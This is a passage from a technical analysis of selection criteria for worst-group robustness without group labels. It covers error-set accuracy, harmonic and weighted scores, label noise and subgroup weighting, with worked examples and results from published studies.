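Suppose that in the invented set, 800 examples have $r_i=0.5$, 200 have $r_i=1$, and ERM never misclassifies the remaining 9,000. The reference then misclassifies about 400 of the 800 and all of the 200, for a total of about 600. The copy gets half of those 400 right and none of the 200, so its accuracy on the reference's mistakes is 200 out of 600, or 33%. It also misclassifies about 200 examples that the reference got right, so its average accuracy is again 94%. If the two models swapped roles, the reference would score 33% on the copy's mistakes.

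This free score depends on how consistent the mistakes are between runs. Each row below has about 600 mistakes and an average accuracy of 94%.

| Examples that ERM runs misclassify | Expected $P$ of a retrained copy |
|---|---|
| 600 examples, every time | 0% |
| 200 every time and 800 half the time | 33% |
| 1,200 examples, half the time | 50% |
| All 10,000 examples, 6% of the time | 94% |

A candidate with a $P$ of 40% has made real progress in the first row, but in the last two rows it has done worse than an ERM model retrained with a different seed. The developer can measure the baseline without group labels by training a few ERM copies and scoring them like any other candidate. If the baseline is 33%, a candidate at 40% has corrected about 40 more examples than a copy would.

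Averaging $P$ over several references, as in the last section, makes the baseline steadier but doesn't lower it, since a fresh copy's expected score is 33% on each error set. If four references are also candidates, each scores zero on its own set and about 33% on the other three, for an average of 25%, so they would rank below a fresh copy that is no better. Scoring each reference only on the other references' mistakes removes this penalty.

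Another option is to keep only the examples that all $K$ references misclassify, which lowers the baseline to $1-\mathbb{E}[r^{K+1}]/\mathbb{E}[r^K]$. With two references, the shared set has about 400 examples and a copy scores 25%; with four, it has about 250 and a copy scores 10%. The drawbacks are that the set is smaller and that the examples every ERM model gets wrong are also the most likely to have a wrong class label.

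### Wrong class labels put a ceiling on the score

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 validation examples have the wrong class label. The reference predicts the true class for about 95 of them, and these correct predictions count as mistakes. The error set then contains about 95 mislabelled examples and 505 genuine mistakes. A perfect classifier would get all 95 "wrong", so its $P$ would be 505 out of 600, or about 84%, despite an average accuracy of 99%.

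Mislabelled examples are 1% of the validation set but 16% of the error set. The enrichment formula applies to them as it does to minority examples, because a good model's prediction conflicts with the wrong label. If 300 labels were wrong and the reference still made 600 apparent mistakes, the ceiling on error-set accuracy would drop to about 52%. Keeping only the mistakes shared by four references would also lower the ceiling. If the 95 mislabelled examples are among the 200 that every run gets wrong, they make up 38% of the 250 shared mistakes.

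A ceiling common to all candidates would not change their ranking, but mislabelled examples can, because a candidate gets credit whenever it predicts the wrong class recorded as the label. If two candidates do equally well on the other examples, one that predicts the recorded class on 30 of the 95 mislabelled examples scores 5 points higher on $P$ than one that classifies all 95 correctly.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) models wrong labels as symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped, and lists human error, data corruption and malice as possible causes. The calculation above also assumes that wrong labels are independent of the spurious attribute. If the background misled annotators into labeling waterbirds on land as landbirds, a reference model that relies on the background would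 predict the same wrong labels. Those examples would stay out of the error set, and the ceiling would be higher. A candidate that recognized the birds would lose average accuracy instead.

The harm from wrong labels depends on how the developer collects the examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested its training method, POTER, with 30% of the class labels flipped in the validation images that guide its weighting. WGA on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%. POTER doesn't pick those images for being misclassified, so the share of wrong labels stays at 30%. An error set can have a much higher share. If 30% of a validation set's labels were wrong and the reference predicted the true class 95% of the time, about 89% of the error set would be mislabelled, and a perfect classifier would have a $P$ of 11%.

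### How precise the score is

For a fixed reference, the standard error of $P$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}(P)=\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{|E|}}.$$

With 600 examples and a $P$ of 0.5, the standard error of $P$ is 2.0 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. Average accuracy on the full 10,000 examples has a standard error of only 0.24 points at 94%. A Waterbirds validation set with the training proportions is expected to produce only about 32 mistakes, so the standard error of $P$ would be close to 9 points. None of these figures includes the variation from training a different reference model.

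Comparisons between candidates are somewhat more precise, because examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the first candidate gets 75 of the 600 examples right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 45 right that the first gets wrong. The gap in accuracy is 5 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Scoring them on separate sets of 600 would raise the standard error to about 2.9 points.

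Searching over many candidates also biases the best observed score upward. If 50 candidates all had a true $P$ of 50% and independent sampling errors, the highest observed score would average about 54.6%, and the developer would be choosing by luck. Real candidates share the validation set and many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it grows quickly as the error set shrinks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case with only two minority examples in the validation data. A long hyperparameter search can find a model that gets both right by chance, and the study gives this as a likely reason why validation results were much better than test results.

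Such noise can make a worst-group criterion worse than an average. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss for several learning algorithms, over 20 runs at each of two sample sizes. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss lowered worst-group loss. With 260, it was unreliable, and one algorithm ended up with a higher worst-group loss than when tuned by total loss. The paper recommends total loss when validation data are scarce. Its groups were known, and inferring groups adds further error, so $P$ is unlikely to separate close candidates when a developer has only a few dozen mistakes.

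### The worst accuracy over inferred groups

The published evidence on how well such scores track WGA comes from close relatives of $P$. Bardenhagen and colleagues give every validation example an inferred group label $g$, which is 1 if the reference misclassifies the example and 0 otherwise. They compute the candidate's worst accuracy over these groups and average the result over $K$ references:

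$$C(f)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min_{g}\;\mathrm{Acc}\big(f;\,V_{k,g}\big),$$

where $V_{k,g}$ contains the validation examples that reference $k$ puts in group $g$.

If $g$ alone defines the groups, the two groups are the error set and everything else. Suppose a candidate correctly classifies 270 of the 600 examples in the error set and 9,212 of the other 9,400. Its accuracies are 45% and 98%, so with one reference its score is the minimum, 45%, which equals $P$. The minimum differs from $P$ only when a candidate does better on the error set than elsewhere. Such candidates are rare, but using the minimum protects against a model that corrects the reference's mistakes by failing on examples the reference classified correctly.

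The poster doesn't specify whether class also divides the groups, as it does in the usual definition of WGA, and this can change a candidate's score a lot. Suppose 150 of the 600 mistakes belong to one class and 450 to the other, and the candidate gets 30 and 240 right. Its $P$ is still 45%, but its accuracy on the first class is 20%. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* does divide by class, and scores a candidate by either the mean or the minimum accuracy over its cells of true class and biased prediction. The minimum worked better on tasks with few classes, probably because more classes leave fewer mistakes in each cell. With five classes, 600 mistakes are spread over 20 cells, an average of 30 per cell, so the lowest of the 20 accuracies depends heavily on chance.

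Bardenhagen and colleagues plotted their criterion against WGA computed from true group labels on CelebA and on a set of coloured digits. They describe the correlation as good on both but don't give a coefficient. Criterion values in the CelebA plot range from near zero to about 0.75, so the plot includes many poor models. Separating those from good models is easier than ranking the best few.

They report that their full procedure significantly outperforms ERM and, according to the abstract, recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use true group labels. This is encouraging, but the result reflects training as well as selection. The candidates were trained with importance weighting or group DRO on examples that a biased model had sorted in the same way. A good final WGA therefore supports the combination of training and selection, but gives less reason to trust the criterion for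 choosing between unrelated methods. In that setting, the criterion could favour candidates trained to correct the mistakes of the same reference model used to score them.

Their procedure also fixes the reference before searching over final models, whereas tuning JTT requires training a second model for every setting of the first. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) estimates that, for methods that infer groups, evaluating the inferred groups directly reduces the compute needed for model selection by a factor of about 100.

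### Pseudo worst-group accuracy

Garg and colleagues' criterion, pseudo worst-group accuracy (pWGA), has the most detailed test against true group labels. They use it with a tree of classifiers trained in rounds. After round one, they assign the examples the model misclassified in each class to that class's hard branch and the rest to its easy branch. In round two, the model learns to predict the branch as well as the class, so on Waterbirds it has four possible outputs, an easy and a hard one for each kind of bird. Round three splits each branch again.

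To compute pWGA, Garg and colleagues group the validation examples by the round-two branch the current model predicts for them, and take the lowest accuracy among the branches. They use the round-two branches even when scoring a round-three model, so that the groups don't become too small.

Unlike the error set, these groups change with the model, so two candidates with the same pWGA may have been scored on different examples. pWGA also measures something different from WGA. Every branch belongs to one class, so the accuracy within a predicted branch is the share of examples sent there that have that class, while WGA is the share of a true group that the model gets right. If a model sent all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set to the same branch as the 3,498 landbirds on land, its WGA would be zero, but the accuracy in that branch would be 98.4%. Only the accuracy in other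 branches could reveal the problem. Branch accuracy can also be misleadingly low. Garg and colleagues warn that under severe class imbalance, a small rate of misrouting can fill a hard branch with examples from a much larger, easy class.

They use pWGA to decide how many rounds to keep. Round $t$ qualifies if

$$\mathrm{pWGA}^{(t)}\;\ge\;p^{\star}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^{\star}(1-p^{\star})}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

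where $p^{\star}$ is the best pWGA so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation examples in the worst group. If the round fails, training stops and they return the round with the highest pWGA. They call the margin a Wilson tolerance, but the square root is the ordinary standard error used above for $P$. With a best value of 82% and 100 examples in the worst group, the margin is 7.5 points, so a deeper tree survives unless its pWGA falls below about 74.5%. The same rule applied to $P$ on 600 examples would treat candidates within about 4 points of a leader at 50% as tied.

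To test the criterion, they computed the Spearman correlation between validation pWGA and true WGA on held-out data, across the epochs of rounds two and three. The coefficient is 1 if both measures rank the epochs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The other two columns give levels after round two, and all figures are means over five seeds. ISIC is a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear alongside benign lesions. The paper evaluates it by the area under the ROC curve, so its levels aren't comparable with the others.

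| Dataset | Validation pWGA | Test WGA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 70.2% | 86.1% | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 79.2% | 72.3% | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 82.1% | 87.8% | 0.87 |
| ISIC | – | – | 0.71 |
| UMNIST | 78.1% | 94.4% | 0.43 |

pWGA values are poor estimates of WGA. UMNIST has a slightly lower pWGA than the coloured digits but a WGA 22 points higher. pWGA is much better at ranking epochs within a dataset, at least on the first three datasets. But these correlations compare epochs of the same training run, and early epochs often score badly on both measures, which raises the correlation. They don't measure how well pWGA ranks finished candidates from different methods, which is a harder task.

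The choice of depth is also a weak test, because it made little difference to WGA. The rule gave a WGA of 88.0% on Waterbirds, 86.1% on CelebA, 72.9% on the coloured digits and 93.7% on UMNIST. Always stopping after round two would have given the figures in the table, which differ from these by at most 0.7 points. Garg and colleagues also used pWGA to choose hyperparameters, trying 50 to 100 settings per dataset. This is closer to the developer's task, and the 88.0% on Waterbirds is slightly above the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reached with JTT and group-labelled validation data. Without an oracle choice among the same settings, though, we can't tell how much WGA was lost by selecting with pWGA.

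Garg and colleagues attribute the 0.43 on UMNIST to mild simplicity bias, since the round-one model already classifies many 8s correctly. The hard branch for digits 5–9 still receives 71.4% of the 8s at test time, but it no longer corresponds cleanly to the minority group, so pWGA tracks WGA poorly. They add that the high final WGA suggests the criterion can still work despite moderate misrouting.

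Their other results suggest that misrouting is only part of the explanation. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair receives 73.3% of the blond men, almost the same fraction, but the correlation is the highest of the five datasets. A narrower range of WGA on UMNIST probably contributes. If most UMNIST epochs have a WGA in the nineties, small random differences determine their order, and even a fairly accurate proxy would rank them badly. The coefficient also varied far more between seeds on UMNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.08 or less on the other datasets.

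## Combining error-set accuracy with average accuracy

In the invented validation set, the reference model misclassifies 600 of 10,000 examples. With only two classes, reversing all of its predictions would make those 600 right and the other 9,400 wrong. The reversed classifier would have an error-set accuracy $P$ of 100% and an average accuracy $A$ of 6%, yet ranking models by $P$ alone would put it first. A training method that puts too much weight on an ERM model's mistakes can also raise $P$ while lowering $A$, though to a lesser degree.

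The harmonic score guards against this by combining the two accuracies:

$$H=\frac{2AP}{A+P}.$$

$H$ lies between the smaller of the two accuracies and their arithmetic mean, and it is never more than twice the smaller one. The reversed classifier scores only 11%. The reference still scores zero, so it has to be excluded from the ranking. No published study seems to have tested $H$ itself as a selection rule, so this analysis relies on arithmetic, supplemented by results for related scores.

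### The exchange rate between the two accuracies

Differentiating $H$ shows how much average accuracy a candidate can lose for each point of $P$ it gains:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial P}=\frac{2A^2}{(A+P)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial A}=\frac{2P^2}{(A+P)^2}.$$

A small gain in $P$ raises $H$ by $(A/P)^2$ times as much as the same gain in $A$. The two gains have the same effect when $A$ and $P$ are equal. The factor is 2.4 at $A=92\%$ and $P=60\%$, and 22.6 at $A=95\%$ and $P=20\%$. When $P$ is that low, average accuracy has almost no influence on the score. With $P$ fixed at 20%, raising $A$ from 95% to 100% raises $H$ only from 33.0% to 33.3%.

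$A$ also includes the error set, so $H$ counts those examples twice. If $e$ is the share of validation examples in the error set and $R$ is a candidate's accuracy on the rest, then

$$A=eP+(1-e)R.$$

Correcting one of the 600 mistakes raises $P$ by 1/600 and $A$ by 1/10,000. Correcting any other example raises only $A$, by 1/10,000. An error-set example is therefore worth

$$1+\frac{1}{e}\left(\frac{A}{P}\right)^2$$

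times as much as any other. At $A=92\%$ and $P=60\%$ this is about 40. Only the leading 1 comes from the double counting; the other 39 come from the small size of the error set and from the exchange rate. Using $R$ in place of $A$ removes the double counting and gives the reversed classifier a score of exactly zero, but with an error set this small it rarely changes the ranking otherwise.

### Three candidates

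Suppose the developer has three candidates, X, Y and Z. The table also includes a retrained ERM copy, with the 33% baseline from the earlier example, and a classifier that guesses at random between the two classes. Distance is from the ideal point, where both accuracies are 100%, so lower is better.

| Model | $A$ | $P$ | $H$ | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 20% | 33% | 57.5% | 20% | 0.80 |
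| Y | 92% | 60% | 73% | 76.0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Z | 70% | 85% | 77% | 77.5% | 70% | 0.34 |
| ERM copy | 94% | 33% | 49% | 63.7% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.71 |

Z ranks first on all four scores, although its average accuracy is 22 points below Y's. Compared with Y, it corrects 150 more of the reference's mistakes but makes 2,350 more mistakes on the other examples. Sampling error does not explain Z's 4-point lead in $H$, because with 600 examples in the error set, the standard error of Y's $H$ is about 1.5 points. With only 32 examples, the standard error would be about 6 points, and a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

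Whether Z is also the wrong choice for worst-group accuracy depends on the reference. Z's WGA on these data can't exceed its average accuracy of 70%. Y's accuracy is 60% on the reference's mistakes and 94% elsewhere. Suppose these rates hold within every group. If the reference misclassifies 27% of the worst group, as Liu and colleagues' ERM model did with waterbirds on land, Y gets about 85% of that group right, while Z gets only about 69% of the majority examples right, so Y is clearly better. If the reference misclassifies 98% of the worst group, Y's accuracy there is about 61%, and Z has the higher WGA. Their WGAs are equal when the reference misclassifies about 74% of the group. So using $H$ to choose Z would be right with a very biased reference, but wrong with an ordinary ERM model.

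Random guessing scores slightly higher on $H$ than the ERM copy, because guessing gets half of any set right, including the error set, while the copy gets only a third of the error set right. The minimum also ranks guessing higher, but the arithmetic mean and the distance rank the copy higher.

### What each rule prefers

The arithmetic mean trades the two accuracies one for one at every level. A developer who cares more about the average can give it a larger weight $w$:

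$$wA+(1-w)P.$$

Y scores higher than Z once $w$ exceeds 0.53. For a weighted harmonic mean, $1/\big(w/A+(1-w)/P\big)$, the threshold is 0.59. A small change in $w$ can therefore reverse the choice, and the validation data cannot determine what $w$ should be.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) sets the weight according to how much group information is available. If a fraction $p$ of the minority examples have group labels, it selects models by a weighted mean that gives weight $p$ to worst-group performance on the labelled fraction and $1-p$ to average validation performance. With no labels, it uses only the average. The weight reflects how far a developer can trust the worst-group figure, not how much the worst group should count.

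The balanced accuracy in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* is also an arithmetic mean. With two classes, it is the mean of $P$ and $R$, each averaged over the classes. The biased classifier, its reversed version and random guessing would all score 50%.

The minimum depends only on the lower accuracy, which is usually $P$, so this rule ranks models by $P$ unless $A$ falls below it. Y could lose 32 points of average accuracy and keep the same score. Ignoring the average can do harm even when the groups are known and data are plentiful. In the larger of the two experiments in *ShakyPrepend*, tuning one algorithm, Sleeping Expert, for its worst group greatly increased total loss and only slightly reduced worst-group loss.

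Distance to the ideal point comes from research on fairness, where the second quantity is usually one minus a performance gap between groups. For $A$ and $P$ it is

$$D=\sqrt{(1-A)^2+(1-P)^2}.$$

Under this rule, one point of $P$ is worth $(1-P)/(1-A)$ points of $A$, so the accuracy further from perfect gets more weight. For Y, one point of $P$ is worth 5 points of $A$, about twice as many as under $H$.

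Researchers also disagree about where to put the ideal point. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) divides each quantity by the best value any model achieved, then measures the distance to (1, 1). One of its models had an accuracy of 74.5% against a best of 74.9%, and a fairness score of 81.5% against a best of 92.9%. The ratios are 0.995 and 0.877, so the distance is 0.123. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses perfect scores as the ideal when choosing a training step, but the best observed values when choosing hyperparameters.

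If the ideal point is set to the best observed values, adding a poor candidate can change the order of two better ones. Among X, Y and Z, the best values are 95% for $A$ and 85% for $P$, and Z (at a distance of 0.250) ranks just above Y (0.252). Adding a candidate with an $A$ of 96% and a $P$ of 40% moves the ideal point, and Y (now 0.253) ranks above Z (0.260), even though the added candidate is much worse than both, at 0.45. A fixed ideal point avoids this problem.

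*Fair Enough* (2023) recommends the distance for comparing fairness methods in language processing, but notes that the distance describes one model and not a method's full range of trade-offs. The paper also argues that the selection rule should depend on the application, and that inconsistent rules make published methods very hard to compare.

### The Align-Conflict score

The closest published precedent for $H$ comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*. They call majority examples bias-aligned and minority examples bias-conflicting. Their Align-Conflict (AC) score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on the two kinds of validation example:

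$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{2\,a_{\text{align}}\,a_{\text{conf}}}{a_{\text{align}}+a_{\text{conf}}}.$$

They compared it with average validation accuracy for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints. The table shows the resulting test accuracy on bias-conflicting examples, averaged over nine training methods. The left column gives the share of these examples in the training and validation data. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which the class is age and the spurious attribute is gender.

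| Conflicting share | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, AC | Coloured digits, average | Coloured digits, AC | BFFHQ, average | BFFHQ, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.3% | 52.1% | 24.3% | 35.2% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| 1% | 36.1% | 54.8% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| 2% | 34.4% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 61.1% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 69.9% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

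On Waterbirds the gain is between 18 and 21 points until conflicting examples reach 20% of the data. On the coloured digits it disappears at 5%, and on BFFHQ it never exceeds 3 points. A selection criterion can only help if some candidate models do much better than others on the conflicting examples, and there may have been few such models on BFFHQ.

The Waterbirds gains came with lower accuracy on bias-aligned images. At a conflicting share of 0.5%, Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on the whole balanced test set rose from 60.8% to 66.4%. Half of the test images are bias-aligned, so we can calculate from the overall figures that accuracy on those images fell from 88.2% to 80.7%. On data with the training proportions, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between Y and Z, but much milder.

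Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to mark each validation example as aligned or conflicting. Their experiments don't test replacing those marks with a reference model's mistakes. If the reference model followed the spurious attribute perfectly, its mistakes would be exactly the conflicting examples, and AC would equal the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. A real error set also contains majority examples and examples with wrong class labels, so the gains will probably be smaller.

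Their comparison also leaves open whether the harmonic mean is better than other means. Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021) studied that question with known groups in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*. They fitted logistic regression models to simulated data from a large and a small group and compared criteria for choosing hyperparameters. Their preferred measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Averaging AUC over groups worked better than computing it on all examples together, and better than subtracting the disparity between groups from the average. The harmonic mean was more robust than the arithmetic mean when the groups differed in size.

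They then used the harmonic mean to tune models of COVID-19 mortality for 11,594 patients in four age groups, the smallest with 8% of the patients. This gives some support to the harmonic mean, but AUCs for different groups are often fairly close together. For AUCs of 80% and 70%, the harmonic and arithmetic means differ by only 0.3 points. The choice of mean matters much more for X's accuracies of 95% and 20%, where the two means differ by 24 points.

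### Setting a floor on average accuracy

Instead of fixing an exchange rate, a developer can decide how much average accuracy the application needs and choose the highest $P$ among the candidates that reach it:

$$\max_f P(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(f)\ge a_{\min}.$$

A floor of 91% excludes Z, so the developer selects Y. Any floor above 70% and up to 92% leads to the same choice, so the developer doesn't need to set it very precisely. A floor of 93% would leave only X, which does worse on the error set than the ERM copy.

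This rule rejects any candidate whose average accuracy is below the floor, however high its $P$, and ignores differences in average accuracy above the floor. It rejects a candidate with an average accuracy of 90.9% even if its $P$ is 80%, although the standard error of $A$ is about 0.3 points with 10,000 examples. Ranking the eligible candidates by $H$ gives average accuracy some weight above the floor and still excludes Z and random guessing.

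The floor can also be set relative to an ordinarily trained model's accuracy. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park et al., 2023) reports each method's smallest fairness gap among models with at least 95% of that accuracy. With an ERM accuracy of 94%, the floor would be 89.3%, which again selects Y. The fairness gap is the largest difference in accuracy between groups within a class, averaged over classes. The paper also gives every combination of group and class equal weight when averaging accuracy, because most of its datasets are heavily skewed. Both calculations need group labels. Without them, a floor can apply only to the plain average, which depends mostly on the majority groups.

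Setting a very high minimum accuracy can leave candidates that the other criterion can't rank. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) studied a case where selecting by accuracy on data like the training data gave 85.4% accuracy on such data but 11.0% in a test environment where the training correlation no longer held. It then tried various minimum accuracies and chose among the models that met each one using measures of stability across environments. One such measure worked about as well as the paper's own until the minimum became high. The selected models then came from ordinary ERM training, and the measure failed to rank them by test accuracy.

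### Evidence from accuracy bands

The nearest published test of average accuracy paired with an ERM model's validation mistakes comes from Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*. Their method, Antigone, has three steps:

1. Train many ERM models with different settings and record which validation examples each one gets right or wrong.
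2. Choose as reference the model for which the average image of the correct examples is furthest from the average image of the incorrect ones.
3. Tune another training method using the reference's correct and incorrect examples as pseudo-groups, while keeping average accuracy within a chosen band.

For worst-group accuracy (WGA), they divide the pseudo-groups by class and take the lowest of the four accuracies. On CelebA, blond men made up 65% of the blond examples that the reference misclassified and 4% of those it got right. When they used the pseudo-groups to tune JTT, choosing the reference by the distance between average images instead of by ordinary ERM tuning raised the final WGA by 5.7 points.

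Their theoretical argument concerns gaps between groups. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the "correct" pseudo-group really belongs to the disadvantaged group, a share $\beta$ of the "incorrect" one belongs to the advantaged group, and this mixing is random. Then two common fairness gaps shrink by a constant factor:

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$, a true gap of 20 points appears as 12 and a true gap of 10 appears as 6, so the candidates stay in the same order. The result doesn't cover WGA, and Veldanda and colleagues accept that a classifier's mistakes are not random. When they replaced their pseudo-groups with artificial ones that mixed at random, the best WGA on CelebA rose from 66.7% to 73.9%.

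They tuned JTT on CelebA within five bands of average validation accuracy. The table compares test worst-group accuracy (WGA) after tuning with pseudo-groups and with true groups. Plain ERM had an average accuracy of 95.8% and a WGA of 38.7%.

| Average accuracy band | WGA, pseudo-groups | WGA, true groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94–95% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 3.1 |
| 93–94% | 62.6% | 67.9% | 5.3 |
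| 92–93% | 68.1% | 72.5% | 4.4 |
| 91–92% | 63.2% | 77.3% | 14.1 |
| 90–91% | 63.1% | 78.6% | 15.5 |

With true groups, WGA kept rising as the bands moved down. With pseudo-groups, it peaked at 92–93% and then fell, though variation between runs makes the exact position of the peak uncertain. It is clearer that the gap between the two widened as the bands moved down. Pseudo-groups lead to almost as good a choice as true groups when the band allows only a small loss of average accuracy, but when it allows a larger loss, the search can find models that do well on the pseudo-groups without doing better on the true ones. This is the strongest evidence for limiting how much average accuracy to give up for $P$.

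A developer without group labels couldn't have known that 92–93% was the best band, and the best band probably differs between datasets. On Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting income, Veldanda and colleagues tuned ARL, which trains a second model to find and upweight high-loss examples. With pseudo-groups, WGA rose from 59.7% in the highest accuracy band to 65.9% in the lowest, with no peak in between. But all four bands were within two points of the ERM model's 84.7% accuracy, so the search stayed closer to that model's accuracy than it did on CelebA.

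How much WGA is lost also depends on the training method. AFR retrains only the last layer of an ERM network, giving more weight to examples on which the network did badly. Tuning it with pseudo-groups gave a WGA of 81% on CelebA and 82% on Waterbirds, compared with 82% and 84% with true groups. Since most of the network stays fixed, a candidate may have fewer ways to do well on the pseudo-groups without also doing well on the true groups.

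### Comparing candidates with a tuned ERM model

Another approach is to limit the harm to each group instead of the loss of average accuracy. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, select models in two stages. They first choose an ERM model by its distance to an ideal point whose coordinates are the best accuracies that any ERM candidate reached on each group. They then compare the models from each other training method with this baseline, and look for a candidate in the following order:

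- If any models improve on the baseline for both groups, take the one with the smallest accuracy gap.
- Otherwise, look at models that help the disadvantaged group but harm the advantaged one, and again take the smallest gap.
- If there are none, look at models that harm both groups, and take the one closest to the baseline.

They reject models that help the advantaged group and harm the disadvantaged one. They also found that many specialized methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ERM model, so tuning the baseline properly matters.

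The selected model's category often changed between validation and test data. Tan and colleagues applied the procedure to 13 methods on seven datasets, with one combination missing, and the category stayed the same in 49 of 90 cases. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images, improved both groups on all seven datasets in both validation and testing. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, did so on all seven in validation but on only two in testing. So lucky validation results can lead to a poor choice of model even with true group labels.

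Without group labels, the error set and the remaining examples are the natural substitutes for the two groups. The baseline can't be the reference, because it scores 0% on the error set and 100% on the rest by construction, so no candidate could improve on both. A retrained ERM copy works better. In the invented set, it gets 33% of the error set and 98% of the rest right. X scores 20% and 99.8%, so the procedure rejects it. Y and Z both do better than the copy on the error set and worse on the rest, so they fall in the same category. The gap between the two accuracies is 34 points for Y and 16 for Z, so the procedure selects Z unless the developer also sets a minimum average accuracy.

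## When errors are concentrated in a few subgroups

The invented validation set has had no groups so far. Suppose now that its 10,000 examples belong to three groups, which the developer can't see. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and the reference misclassifies a fraction $e_g$ of them, the group contributes $n_g e_g$ examples to the error set. Error-set accuracy is then

$$P(f)=\sum_g s_g\,P_g(f),\qquad s_g=\frac{n_g e_g}{\sum_h n_h e_h},$$

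where $P_g(f)$ is the candidate's accuracy on the mistakes from group $g$. So $P$ is a weighted mean, and each group's weight is its share of the reference's mistakes. WGA is a minimum, in which a group of 100 counts as much as a group of 9,000.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on synthetic survey samples, warns that accuracy over a full sample is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. $P$ is instead dominated by the groups with the most mistakes, which can be large groups with moderate error rates.

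| Group | Examples | Reference accuracy | Mistakes | Weight in $A$ | Weight in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 9,000 | 98% | 180 | 90% | 30% |
| Middle | 900 | 60% | 360 | 9% | 60% |
| Small | 100 | 40% | 60 | 1% | 10% |

The error set raises the small group's weight from 1% to 10%, as intended. But it gives the middle group six times as much weight as the small group, even though the reference model does better on the middle group.

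### A choice that no weighting can correct

Consider two new candidates, M and N.

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the large group | 97% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the middle group | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the small group | 40% | 80% |
| Mistakes corrected, large group | 60 of 180 | 50 of 180 |
| Mistakes corrected, middle group | 290 of 360 | 210 of 360 |
| Mistakes corrected, small group | 10 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
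| Average accuracy $A$ | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Error-set accuracy $P$ | 60.0% | 50.8% |
| Harmonic score $H$ | 73.8% | 65.9% |
| WGA | 40% | 80% |

$H$ selects M, whose WGA is 40 points lower than N's. M is no better than the reference on the small group, because it corrects 10 mistakes there and makes 10 new ones. N corrects 35 more of that group's mistakes than M does, which adds 5.8 points to N's $P$. But M corrects 80 more mistakes than N in the middle group and 10 more in the large group, which adds 13.3 and 1.7 points to M's $P$.

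Because M is ahead on both $A$ and $P$, any score that rises with both selects M, whatever the weights. M also wins if the developer ranks models by the minimum of the two, by distance to a fixed ideal point, or by $P$ among models that meet a set threshold for $A$. In the earlier comparison of Y and Z, the developer had to decide how much average accuracy to give up, but here the developer can't tell from $A$ and $P$ that there is anything to decide.

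A larger validation set of the same kind would make the wrong choice more certain, because M already leads in $P$ by about three standard errors. A more biased reference wouldn't change the ranking either. If it misclassified all 100 members of the small group, the error set would grow to 640 examples, and M would still lead by 61% to 53%.

### When one group supplies nearly all the mistakes

Concentrated errors can also make $P$ more reliable. Suppose that 540 of the 600 mistakes come from the worst group, so that its weight $s$ is 0.9. If one candidate leads another by $\delta$ in $P$, its lead on that group's mistakes is at least

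$$\frac{\delta-(1-s)}{s},$$

since the other groups together can account for at most $1-s$ of the difference. A lead of more than 10 points therefore guarantees that the leader has corrected more of the worst group's mistakes. For the small group in the table, where $s$ is 0.1, the same guarantee would need a lead of more than 90 points. The guarantee doesn't cover new mistakes that a candidate makes in the group.

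Waterbirds is less favourable than it looks because most of the errors fall in one group. Liu and colleagues' ERM model is expected to make about 169 mistakes on the standard validation set, of which 124 are landbirds on water and 36 are waterbirds on land. The model is almost equally accurate on the two groups, but landbirds on water have more than three times the weight in $P$. This does no harm if a candidate stops relying on the background and improves on both groups. But a candidate that merely predicts "landbird" more often can gain more landbirds on water than it loses waterbirds on land, which raises $P$ while lowering WGA.

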